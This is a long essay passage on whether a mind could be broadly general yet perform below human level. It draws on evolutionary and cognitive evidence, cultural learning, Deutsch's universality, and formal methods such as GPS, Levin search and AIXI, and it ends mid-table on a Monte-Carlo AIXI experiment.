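In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) calls AIs with this sort of profile "savant systems". As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain the term, these systems exceed humans in some respects and fall short in others. Schneider includes today's chatbots among them. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", which behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. To qualify as strict AGI, a chatbot would have to improve where it is weak and be "dumbed down" where it is strong. Nobody has much reason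 to do the dumbing down, so she warns that people who wait for a humanlike machine as the sign that superintelligence is near may never see one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that overall intelligence has a well-defined human level. But they concede that if intelligence could be measured on a line, a system that progressed smoothly from below us to above us would have to pass the human point. It wouldn't need a human profile at that point, just as hikers can pass the three-quarter mark on a mountain by different paths. Our machine, which improves at everything in proportion, passes 100 under every rule in the table, but at very different times, and its profile doesn't look human at any of them.

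I think they are right that no weighting is correct for all purposes, although some weights suit a particular purpose better than others. A warehouse manager who needs someone to plan routes, write reports and lift boxes can weight those tasks by how much of the job each takes up, so "human-level for this job" can be quite precise. But "human-level overall", with no job in mind, has no definite meaning for a profile as uneven as our machine's.

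### Are humans general at all?

The idea that general ability comes with human-level performance also assumes that humans are general, which some researchers deny. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that they are not in *Human ≠ AGI* and in a workshop version, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Machines can learn some things that unaided humans can't, such as how to work out a password from the sound of typing, or how to tell from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke.

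He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose a surgeon cut them and inserted a device that permanently scrambled their order. The signal would contain the same information as before, but LeCun is confident that the brain would never learn to see as well, even if the operation were done in infancy. Our visual system works so well partly because it is specialised for input in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the scene.

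Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition, but the definition is very demanding. A second Arbital entry, reposted as GreaterWrong's *general intelligence*, illustrates this with a tiny program that stores a long random string. The string has been put through a hash function, which is easy to compute forwards and, if it is secure, practically impossible to reverse. The program can identify which string produced the hash, but no other mind that fits inside the physical universe could do so without inspecting or tricking the program. If being general means being able to do whatever any other agent can do, this trivial program prevents everything else from being general, including a superintelligence. Yampolskiy restricts his version to what an agent can efficiently *learn*, which may avoid this case. But he also says that AGI in his sense is equal in capability to superintelligence.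 By that standard, general ability guarantees at least human-level performance simply by definition.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". They think people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. He is much worse at chess than a good computer program, and such a program isn't hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

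Carlsen's losses to computers show that the human level at chess is low, but they don't show that the human range is narrow. Humans can learn chess without having evolved to play it, which is evidence that their range is wide. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar point when he and LeCun argued about this in public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis found it amazing that humans could have *invented* chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. If we took the best chess programs, calculators and databases as the standard for level, the human mind would be a good example of one that is broad but weak.

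Hassabis also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He grants that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but says that brains are approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, even if this is true, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply seems stronger. Even very simple devices can run any program with unlimited memory, so what a brain could do with unlimited resources explains little about how humans differ from chimpanzees.

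They instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI): the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly a system picks up new skills. They don't call this general, because they think that finite resources favor specialists, and that an AI for protein folding should not also do the laundry. But a system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would have enormous breadth in the sense used here, so their dispute with Hassabis is partly about the word "general".

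The comparison with chimpanzees requires only a difference in degree. According to the same Arbital entry, humans aren't perfectly general, since we learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. The entry also describes a bad argument that there is nothing remarkable about humans learning far more than chimpanzees do. In this argument, some small agents can solve problems that much larger minds can't, so there is no perfectly general intelligence, only a continuum of being able to solve more and more problems. The conclusion doesn't follow from the continuum, because differences in degree can still be large, just as some people are much taller than others although no one is perfectly tall.

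*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the concept by comparing humans with the peregrine falcon, which dives through the air at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface of the sea. Neither animal could survive the other's dive, but humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed. One might object that no individual did this, since it took workshops, libraries and thousands of people. An earlier essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, holds that humans with computers and organisations are closer to being general than individual humans are. But living in groups isn't enough to explain the achievement, because chimpanzees do that too and have never built a submarine.

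### When the weights don't matter

Comparisons of breadth have the same difficulty as comparisons of level, because we have no agreed way to count kinds of problem. Yampolskiy points out that humans can't do everything other animals can, such as smell what dogs smell. He also suggests that, averaged over *all possible* problems, a single AI that combined the abilities of 2020's programs would already beat any person. But this too depends on how the problems are weighted. Most possible problems have no pattern to exploit, and if all of them count equally, the "no free lunch" theorems imply that all algorithms do equally well on average. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could escape this by choosing among many algorithms, but a program that does so is itself an algorithm, so the theorems apply to it too.

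Many comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one mind does better than another at every task, it won't rank lower under any rule in the table, however we weigh the tasks. The two can tie, as they do under the capped mean if both score at least 100 on every task. The units don't matter either, because we only need to know which mind did better at each task.

A few exceptions needn't undermine this. In an invented example, an adult human scores 100 on each of five families of task, while a mouse scores 2 on four of them and 150 on the fifth, detecting smells. The mouse has the higher weighted mean only if smell gets at least about two-thirds of the total weight. That weighting might be reasonable for finding truffles, but it would be hard to defend for anything we'd call overall ability. Our machine's lead over the human is much more sensitive to the weights. With equal weights of 20%,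 its mean is 114, but it falls behind if calculation's weight drops below 14% and the other four families share the rest equally.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept at least one robust comparison of this kind, that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than we are "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The argument from weights therefore allows rough rankings when one profile is higher nearly everywhere, but defeats them when each profile is higher on some abilities. For example, a dog reads human gesture and tone of voice better than a chimpanzee, and a crow is far better with tools than a dog. The New Atlantis concludes that asking which of the three is more intelligent isn't really meaningful.

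A broad but subhuman mind can therefore be well defined without a universal scale. A machine that could learn nearly everything people learn, but did nearly all of it worse than they do, would be below human level by any sensible rule. If general ability must come with human-level performance, no such machine can exist. A machine whose scores range from 20 to 300 is not a counterexample to that claim, because people who agree on all its scores can still reasonably disagree about whether it is below human level.

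## What does the human example show?

Humans perform at human level by definition, but their example is still informative because the only clearly broad kind of mind performs at this level and not a much lower one. People often infer from this that breadth and human-level performance go together.

The inference rests on a single case, humans. Someone who had seen only one kind of flying thing, the mute swan, would know that it has wings, white feathers and a weight of about ten kilograms, but watching more swans wouldn't show them which of those features flight requires. Someone who understood lift could work out that the wings are essential and the colour is irrelevant. We have no comparable theory of general intelligence, so we can't tell which features of the human mind it requires.

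Our one case isn't random either. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, raise this problem for a related argument, that human-level AI can't be terribly hard to build because blind evolution produced human intelligence. Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Every civilisation would still find that it had evolved on their own planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, which arises because we can only make observations where observers exist.

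The same effect weakens the inference from broad ability to human-level performance. Suppose a hundred planets each have one species with broad ability. Ninety of these species are too weak ever to develop science, and ten perform at human level. Only the ten will ask whether broad ability must come with human-level performance. Each will see that it has both, just as it would if broad ability had to come with human-level performance.

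Philosophers disagree about how to reason from evidence like this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers. If the group is "species able to ask the question", our own case is equally likely with or without a necessary link, so it isn't evidence either way. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If breadth guaranteed human-level performance, all hundred species would be asking instead of ten, and we would favour the link by ten to one under this rule. But that ratio assumes that every planet has a broad species either way. If broad minds had to be strong, fewer might evolve, and the advantage would shrink or disappear. Shulman and Bostrom also note that people may object to drawing such strong empirical conclusions from almost no observation.

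Other species are better evidence, because we would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Finding a species on another branch with general but weak cognitive ability would show that general ability need not come with human-level performance, and failing to find one is modest evidence that it must. Some of the most likely candidates, such as Neanderthals, can no longer be tested. Shulman and Bostrom count all the other hominids among the species that humans drove to extinction.

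### Taking away the inherited equipment

Humans have specialized abilities in addition to whatever makes our intelligence general. We inherited them from ancestors whom natural selection equipped to walk, run, throw stones and outwit one another. Perhaps a mind could have the general ability without the specialized ones. It would be able to learn roughly as wide a range of things as we do, but would perform worse because it lacked the specialized abilities that help us.

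Suppose an adult scores 100 on each of three tasks. General ability contributes 95 points in algebra, 50 in outwitting a rival and 30 in throwing, and inherited equipment contributes the rest. A mind with the same general ability but without the inherited equipment would score 95, 50 and 30. It could still do all three tasks, but it would rank below a person however we combined the scores.

This works only if the two contributions add. If they multiply, removing the equipment leaves a score of zero on everything, so the remaining mind isn't broad at all. There are reasons to expect some multiplying. People do algebra with symbols laid out on a page, using a visual system that evolved for looking at landscapes and predators. They usually learn it from a teacher, which requires them to follow what the teacher is attending to and trying to convey, and they may do this with much the same equipment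 they use to outwit other people.

The subtraction argument therefore needs equipment that improves performance without being essential to learning. Throwing looks like a good candidate, since people who have never been able to throw can still learn law. Vision is a harder case. Blind people learn law too, but they use hearing and touch in its place, so we can't infer that a mind could do without rich senses altogether.

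Some evolutionary psychologists would expect the leftover mind to be very weak. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the view of Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and others that broad problems are much harder to solve than narrow ones, so animal minds consist of many mechanisms for particular problems, such as finding food or choosing a mate. Cosmides and Tooby wrote that evolution's options for a mind at first seem to be "either general ineptitude or narrow competences". They think humans escaped this choice through flexible reasoning about cause and effect. "General ineptitude" fairly describes a broad but subhuman mind. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, such a mind could be possible and still never evolve, because it would be no use to the animal that had it.

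Engineers can build minds that would not survive in the wild, and they can add equipment that never evolved. Shulman and Bostrom, like Goertzel, doubt that any machine would be at human level on every task, except perhaps a close copy of a human brain. If our level on each task partly reflects what our ancestors happened to need, a mind with a different history would match us on every task only by coincidence.

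### Brain injury and disability

Selective deficits come closest to testing the subtraction argument in people. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Someone with severe aphasia may be unable to tell from the sentence "the dog chased the boy" who was chasing whom, yet still know that 5 − 11 and 11 − 5 have different answers. Some people with aphasia can also solve logic puzzles and play chess. They have lost much of their language but kept much of their reasoning, which suggests that the contributions don't simply multiply.

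But these people learned arithmetic and chess before the stroke, when their language was intact. Their abilities show that an adult can use many skills without much language, not that a mind that had never had language could have acquired them.

Aphasia also leaves a deep gap in a person's profile of abilities rather than lowering all of it. A person who scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth still has a median of 100. A clear case of a broad but subhuman mind would have to perform worse on nearly all tasks while keeping its range.

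People with mild intellectual disability usually find most school subjects and complicated planning difficult, but they commonly learn to speak, cook, read simple texts, travel by bus and hold a job. Their range of abilities is still far wider than any other animal's. So breadth doesn't require typical human performance, and if there is a threshold, it must be lower. We can't infer from these cases how much lower it is. We also can't infer whether it would be the same for another mind design, since people with intellectual disabilities share the human design and its inherited equipment.

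It is often unclear whether an injury has removed equipment or damaged a general ability, but one test is how far the effects spread. If someone can no longer recognise faces but learns everything else as before, the injury has probably removed equipment. Damage to the frontal lobes can leave speech and familiar skills intact while making it hard to plan or deal with new situations, which looks more like damage to something general. Severe amnesia is difficult to classify because someone with it may converse and reason normally but retain almost no new facts. How much breadth they have lost depends on whether we count what they can still learn or only what they can do now.

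### Why we might expect to be near the bottom

Even if minds much weaker than ours could be general, there may be a reason ours isn't that weak. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls humans the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were ideally suited to it.

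Suppose a lineage's mental capacity rises slowly over millions of years. Its members eventually become just capable enough to start a civilisation. Technology then develops much faster than brains evolve, so when they begin writing books about intelligence, they are still only slightly above that threshold. According to Boyd and colleagues, behaviourally modern humans were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago. Shulman and Bostrom put our last common ancestor with chimpanzees at about 6 million years ago. On these dates, modern humans have existed for just over 1% of the time since the two lineages split. At a steady rate of evolution, capacity would have risen very little in that time.

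The minimum for civilisation may be much higher than the minimum for breadth. If minds could be broad at a tenth of our level, species at that level might never ask why they weren't more capable. If breadth required about our level, we would be in the same position as now. We should therefore expect to be near the threshold for civilisation whether or not breadth requires human-level performance. This explanation removes one reason for thinking that breadth can't occur at a lower level, but it doesn't show that it can.

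The argument assumes that a shortage of mental capacity was what held civilisation back. But farming began only about 12,000 years ago, long after people were behaviourally modern, so the final delay may have had more to do with climate, population or accumulated knowledge. The argument also assumes that capacity rose in small steps. A single large improvement could have carried the first capable species well past the threshold for civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom's analysis of evolutionary timing suggests at most one extremely improbable step since our split from chimpanzees, which doesn't exclude such a jump.

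A lineage might also become highly intelligent but lack hands or anything else to make tools with. If it later evolved them, its first civilisation would begin with far more than the minimum intelligence needed to start one. Finally, "stupidest" assumes that we can rank possible species by overall ability, though a rough ranking by the abilities that matter for starting a civilisation might be enough for this argument.

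The argument also explains why we don't see a second species at our level, if the first to reach it tends to prevent others from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans may have done this by occupying the niche of dominant tool-user. That wouldn't explain the absence of much weaker broad minds before humans, since no species was in the niche to keep them out.

### Children as unfinished adults

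An eight-year-old has broad abilities at a modest level, so breadth does not require adult performance at every moment. The obvious reply is that children's brains will normally reach adult performance.

To assess this reply, we need to separate a mind's *present performance*, which is what it can do or learn now, from its *potential*, which is what it could eventually do or learn with normal growth and experience. A newborn has almost no breadth in present performance, but its potential breadth is about the same as an adult's. We have to judge breadth and level of performance by the same standard, so we can't combine a newborn's potential breadth with its present performance to show that a mind can be broad but weak.

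The eight-year-old passes this test because she can already learn a wide range of things. Children therefore show that a mind can be broad without *currently* performing like a typical adult, but not that it can be broad without the potential to do so.

That second claim also becomes too easy to defend if any weak but broad machine can be described as on its way to human level, however long it has been stuck. A fair test is whether the mind would reach that level through the growth and learning that are normal for its design. A machine that would need ten times the memory or a new architecture doesn't have the potential in this sense. A mind that learned as widely as an eight-year-old but would never improve much, however long it practised, would be a counterexample. Healthy children are not counterexamples, since they normally develop adult abilities.

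Part of the performance gap between children and adults comes from missing knowledge. An eight-year-old with an adult brain would still need years to learn medicine. Richerson and Boyd (2020) argue in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* that our ancestors' dependence on culture gave humans an extended juvenile period. If so, children perform below adults for so long partly because they have so much to learn from other people.

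### How much of human level belongs to one mind?

Adults depend on other people's knowledge too. In 1845, Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find a northern sea route from the Atlantic to the Pacific. He was an experienced Arctic traveller, and according to Boyd and colleagues, no British polar expedition had been better equipped. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in Netsilik Inuit territory. The island is rich in animals, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". All 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years.

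Boyd and colleagues call cases like this "the lost European explorer experiment", and they describe some of what the crew would have needed to know. To catch a seal in winter, for example, Inuit hunters found its breathing holes under the snow, smelled them to check that they were in use, felt the shape of the chamber with a curved piece of antler, and laid a bit of down over the opening to show when the seal arrived. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He sought out the Netsilik and learned from them how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

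Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) gives another example, the Australian expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills. Stranded along Cooper's Creek, the explorers couldn't fish or hunt, and survived for a time on fish from the local Yandruwandha people and on nardoo, a fern. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, so the men were starving even though their stomachs were full. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King turned to the Yandruwandha for help, and they kept him alive for months until he was rescued.

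These disasters are imperfect evidence. Lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men, and we hear less about stranded travellers who coped. A starving sailor also doesn't have to reinvent every detail of Inuit seal hunting to kill a seal. The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a better case because they already lived in the Arctic. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed the older members of the group who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them. They went without for about forty years, and their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools in about 1862.

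The Polar Inuit's performance got worse in the 1820s, presumably without any decline in their minds, because it depended on knowledge that nobody could rebuild alone. Richerson and Boyd argue that a population of people with "relatively weak individual intelligence" can, over generations, produce adaptations far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent. A very clever person may even damage such an adaptation. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which can still do harm when there is too little left to taste. Someone who reasoned that the long preparation was unnecessary because the food already tasted fine would slowly poison their family.

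The individual mind still matters. Amundsen's crew and Franklin's differed largely in what they knew, but a chimpanzee living with the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain our success. Clarke and Heyes (2017) are sympathetic to this general view in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, their review of Henrich's book.

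Accumulated cultural knowledge raises both the breadth of people's abilities and their level of performance. Nobody can learn contract law in a society without contracts, and nobody does long division well without learning a good method from others. So breadth and level may occur together in modern humans partly because of culture, which makes the human example weaker evidence that the two are linked within the individual mind.

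Culture also changes what Bostrom's threshold might be. The critical ability may have been learning from one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate, rather than inventing technology. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* reports that reliable social learning took hold only among agents of intermediate capacity. Agents with less capacity gave each other unreliable cues, and agents with more had little need to copy. The paper also mentions evidence that knowledge begins to accumulate over generations only once individuals are good enough at solving problems. Such a threshold would still require some minimum ability in individuals, but that minimum could be far below what adults can do today with schools, books and written arithmetic.

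People living 70,000 years ago probably had much the same learning abilities as we do, but they would have scored close to zero on a test of algebra, law and engine repair.

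## Could a mind be general and still weak?

With good teachers, those people could presumably have learned all three subjects. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that any mind able to create explanations can, in principle, understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, any mind that is general at all can, in principle, understand everything we can.

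Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In passages debated in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch considers two ways a mind could surpass ours. It might have only more speed and memory, but then we could make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. Or it might understand things that no amount of extra computing would help us understand. Part of the world would then be inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks believing this is no better than appealing to the supernatural. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his ideas, quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". According to the essay, such minds are limited only by memory and processing speed,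 and one can always add more of both.

Deutsch also guesses that AI will arrive in a single "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. He reasons that the attributes of human thought seem to have arrived together, and he knows of no plausible argument that a mind could have some without the others.

Deutsch's argument would exclude a mind that could explain only, say, half of what we can, but not one that could explain everything we can and still performed very poorly. If explainers differ only in speed and memory, one of them could have very little of either. To show that generality requires human-level performance, we would have to add that a weak explainer can always acquire more speed and memory. That addition concerns how the mind would perform after an upgrade rather than how it performs now.

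Several readers in the discussion doubt that adding pencil and paper is enough. One imagines his kindergarten self working through the logic behind a computer chip. Young children can learn to manipulate the symbols, so he could do each step, but he wouldn't know why he was doing it and couldn't work out a step again if he forgot it. Another reader points out that a truly universal computer has infinite memory, which nobody has. A defender of Deutsch replies that we can make more memory whenever we need it. Extra memory can store a long proof, but the person reading it still has to see how its lines fit together, and a bigger notebook doesn't increase how many things a person can hold in mind at once.

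### A common limit on capacity

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) base a theory on this second kind of limit. They propose that humans are unique because we have more *information capacity*, meaning that we can store more information, and pass more of it between the parts of the mind, in a given time. Many psychologists instead explain human uniqueness by one special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that an adaptation for grammar wouldn't explain why we are also good at mathematics, toolmaking and logic.

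Their best argument is that a learner needs enough memory to detect patterns. Someone who sees AB or ABA has no reason to suspect a repeating pair, but ABAB makes the repetition visible. They formalise this with a computer model that searches for short programs to describe a sequence. For example, it can describe "abbabbabb" by pairing two b's, putting an a in front and repeating the result three times. The model has found a pattern only if its program is shorter than the sequence. Very short sequences generally have no shorter program, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. The model began to find patterns once it could use more than four or five items. A learner with less memory than that would find little structure in the world, whatever it was trying to learn.

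The view that general ability must come with human-level performance depends on something like a threshold below which learning fails to generalise in every field at once. Some observations fit this idea. In one project, researchers raised a bonobo and a child with similar experience of language, using a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of tests, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much longer sentences than he produced, including some that differed only in word order, but he had trouble when a request named two objects together.

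According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, human children become able to handle rules across four items between the ages of three and five. If that is the threshold for general cognitive ability, it is far below adult performance, and a mind could cross it without ever having a better memory than a five-year-old's.

Their theory does give a good reason to expect breadth and level to rise together in animals. They suggest that evolution increased the density of cells in the human brain, which improved learning, memory and self-control together. In one task, participants had to find food under the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, monkeys took 3,508, and children aged three to five took about 200. The same increase in capacity would let children learn more kinds of rules and learn each one faster.

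Engineers can improve some of a machine's abilities without improving the others. They can give it a large working memory but a learning method that needs a million examples, or a fast learning method but hardly any memory. The range of things humans can do also owes a good deal to culture rather than to growth in capacity. According to *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, the signs hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe arguably required about as much information capacity as the earliest forerunners of cuneiform writing.

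Cantlon and Piantadosi also draw on results about computers. By the *space hierarchy theorem*, computers with more memory, relative to the size of the input, can solve strictly more problems, but the theorem doesn't single out a human amount of memory. They cite another result in which a small increase in memory gives a sudden gain. A computer with less working memory than about log(log(n)) for an input of n symbols can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. For an input of 2^64 symbols, about 18 quintillion, log(log(n)) is 6. The exact figure varies between machines by a constant factor, but a jump at a handful of bits doesn't support a threshold anywhere near human level.

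### The same work underneath different tasks

A third argument for the link is that seemingly unrelated tasks share mental work. A cook preparing dinner for forty and a builder putting in a staircase both have to hold a plan in mind, put its steps in order, notice when something has gone wrong and work out which earlier step caused it. A mind that is competent at many such tasks must be good at this shared work, which should make it strong at each of them.

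We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose every task is a chain of steps drawn from the common stock, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. The chance of finishing a task is then the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Chance of getting each step right | 3-step task | 10-step task | 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
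| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 67% |

If most useful tasks take twenty steps, a mind that gets each step right 80% of the time can complete almost none of them in any field, but at 98% it can complete most of them in every field. As its reliability improved, a mind would therefore seem to become general suddenly, and at a high level of ability. This is probably the best explanation of why a threshold might exist.

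However, the table also contains a broad but weak mind. The mind at 80% finishes about half of all three-step tasks, whether they come from the kitchen or the building site. It can make toast and put up a shelf, but it can't cater a wedding or build a staircase. Because fields share work, a mind has much the same limit in each of them, but that limit can be low. The argument could establish human-level performance only if no short tasks were worth doing, but every apprentice begins with short tasks that are worth doing.

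The model also leaves out a mind's ability to catch its own mistakes, which would raise all the figures, and it allows for only one way to do each task. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by a specialised method, without most of the abilities a human player uses. The more tasks can be done by such methods, the less we can infer about a mind's general strength from its success at any of them.

### Reach and resources

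Deutsch's universality concerns what a mind could eventually achieve, while performance is what it can do with limited time and memory. Consider a computer that can run any program but has only 64 bytes of working memory, plus separate storage for the program. With unlimited memory, it could compute anything a supercomputer could. With 64 bytes, it can multiply two 20-digit numbers but can't even store two 100-digit numbers.

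This machine is weak, but it isn't very broad either, because taking away enough memory also takes away breadth. Cantlon and Piantadosi estimate that a person has to remember 12.5 million bits to use a language, which is about 24,000 times what the machine can hold.

A mind could be as general as ours and still perform worse because it is slow. An exact working copy of a human mind that ran a thousand times more slowly could learn everything that we can, provided that its lessons slowed down to match, and it would have the same insights and make the same mistakes. But a minute's thought would take it nearly seventeen hours, and a four-year law degree would take four thousand years. It would do far worse than we do in any conversation, examination or chess game held at our speed, so it would count as broad but subhuman on any test with a normal time limit.

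The slow copy isn't stupid, and on a test without a time limit it would do just as well as the original. But time limits are part of what we ordinarily mean by performing at a human level. Without them, the human standard also becomes hard to define, since a person with unlimited time, paper and patience could carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can. We would learn more from a mind that had a different design and was weak in some other way, because the slow copy is just human intelligence slowed down.

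### The General Problem Solver

Researchers have tried to build general minds directly since the 1950s. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw created the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. According to O'Reilly's *GPS*, the vision behind it was a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of the problem.

GPS works by *means–ends analysis*. It compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If it can't yet take that action, making the action possible becomes a new goal. Suppose we have cold water and want tea. The difference is temperature, which a kettle can reduce. If the kettle is empty, filling it becomes the new goal, and the program repeats the process.

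This procedure isn't specific to tea, so the program could also use it on logic proofs and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. But the program was weak, because the number of possible plans grows so fast with their length. If ten actions are possible at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would check them all in under three hours, but it would need over thirty years for fifteen-step plans. Picking actions that reduce a difference shortens the search, but not by enough for most problems other than puzzles.

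According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career on the limits and inflexibility that had kept these early programs from becoming a wholly general theory of the mind. In a 1969 paper on heuristic programming, he proposed that more general methods tend to be less powerful. A method that works on every problem can use only what is true of every problem, whereas a specialised method can also use what is true of its particular kind of problem. For example, we can find a name in a list of a million by reading from the top, which takes half a million steps on average but works for any list. If the list is alphabetical, we can instead open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. This takes about twenty steps but doesn't work on an unordered list.

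Newell's trade-off is a good reason to expect that a mind with only general methods would be weak, but a mind can have special methods too. Someone who knows two ways to search a list can use the fast one when the list is in order and the slow one otherwise, and so has the breadth of the general method with most of the power of the special one. To do this, a mind has to learn the special methods, store them and recognise when each applies. People seem to do this constantly, which may be how we manage to be both broad and fairly strong. So a broad mind doesn't have to be weak. But the trade-off suggests that strength has to come from something other than the general method, and that a mind could have that method without yet having what would make it strong.

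### Trying every program

The mathematician Leonid Levin described a more extreme method in 1973. *Levin search* applies to any problem whose solutions we can check. It runs every possible program at once, giving shorter programs a larger share of the time, and stops when one of them produces a correct answer. A program that is one bit longer gets half the share, so a program of length ℓ gets 2^(−ℓ) of the total. If that program would take t steps by itself, Levin search finds its answer after about

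t · 2^ℓ steps.

For a 20-bit program that runs in a millionth of a second, the search takes about one second. For an equally fast 100-bit program, it takes about 40 million billion years, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

This gives us something very close to agent A, the imaginary agent that solved every problem up to a low difficulty and none beyond it. Levin's Kt, the difficulty measure in the letter series test, is the length of a program plus the logarithm (to base 2) of its running time, for whichever program makes this sum smallest. Levin search takes about 2^Kt steps. In a day on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the search can solve every checkable problem with a Kt of up to about 46 and almost none above. Doubling the computer's speed raises this limit by one, so raising it by ten would require a computer about a thousand times faster.

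On this scale, Levin search is about as general as a procedure can be, and we can make it as weak as we like by giving it less time. This result is less impressive than it may sound because the scale and the search use the same idea of difficulty. The method also carries nothing over from one problem to the next, and it can't start on problems that have no quick test for the right answer, such as consoling a friend. But it shows that what makes a procedure general can also make it weak, since it tries every program and favors only the shorter ones.

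### AIXI, general and impossible

Marcus Hutter's AIXI applies a similar idea to an agent that has to act in an unknown world. It considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far. Then it picks the plan with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(plan, q)

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and R is the total reward the plan would earn over the next so many steps if q were the true description of the world. Shorter programs count for more, as simpler environments do in Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence.

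Suppose only two programs fit the evidence so far. The first is 10 bits long and predicts a reward for pressing the left-hand button, and the second is 12 bits long and predicts a reward for pressing the right-hand one. The first has four times the weight of the second, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely and presses left. If no reward comes, the first program no longer fits, and AIXI presses right.

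Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove a limit on AIXI's prediction error. If the shortest description of its world is K bits long, its squared errors add up, on average, to at most about 0.69 × K, even over an infinite lifetime. So AIXI is both broad and enormously capable.

But no computer could run AIXI, since it would need to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter also described a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs below a certain length and running time. It is computable in principle, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so like Levin search it is rarely practical. AIXI shows that breadth and strength occur together if resources are unlimited, but to tell whether they must, we need to know what happens when resources are scarce.

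### An approximation that learned small games

Veness and colleagues built a version that runs on an ordinary workstation. It uses simple models instead of all possible programs. These models predict the next bit of experience from up to 96 of the most recent bits, and simpler ones get more weight. Before each move, the agent samples between 250 and 25,000 possible futures, depending on the problem, instead of calculating all of them. It isn't told the rules of a game. It sends an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats.

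They tested it on eight small problems. This is how much experience it needed to play each of them about as well as possible:

| Problem | What the agent has to do | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | find the third of four cells when every cell looks the same | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | find cheese, seeing only the adjoining walls | 2,500 | 1.28 |
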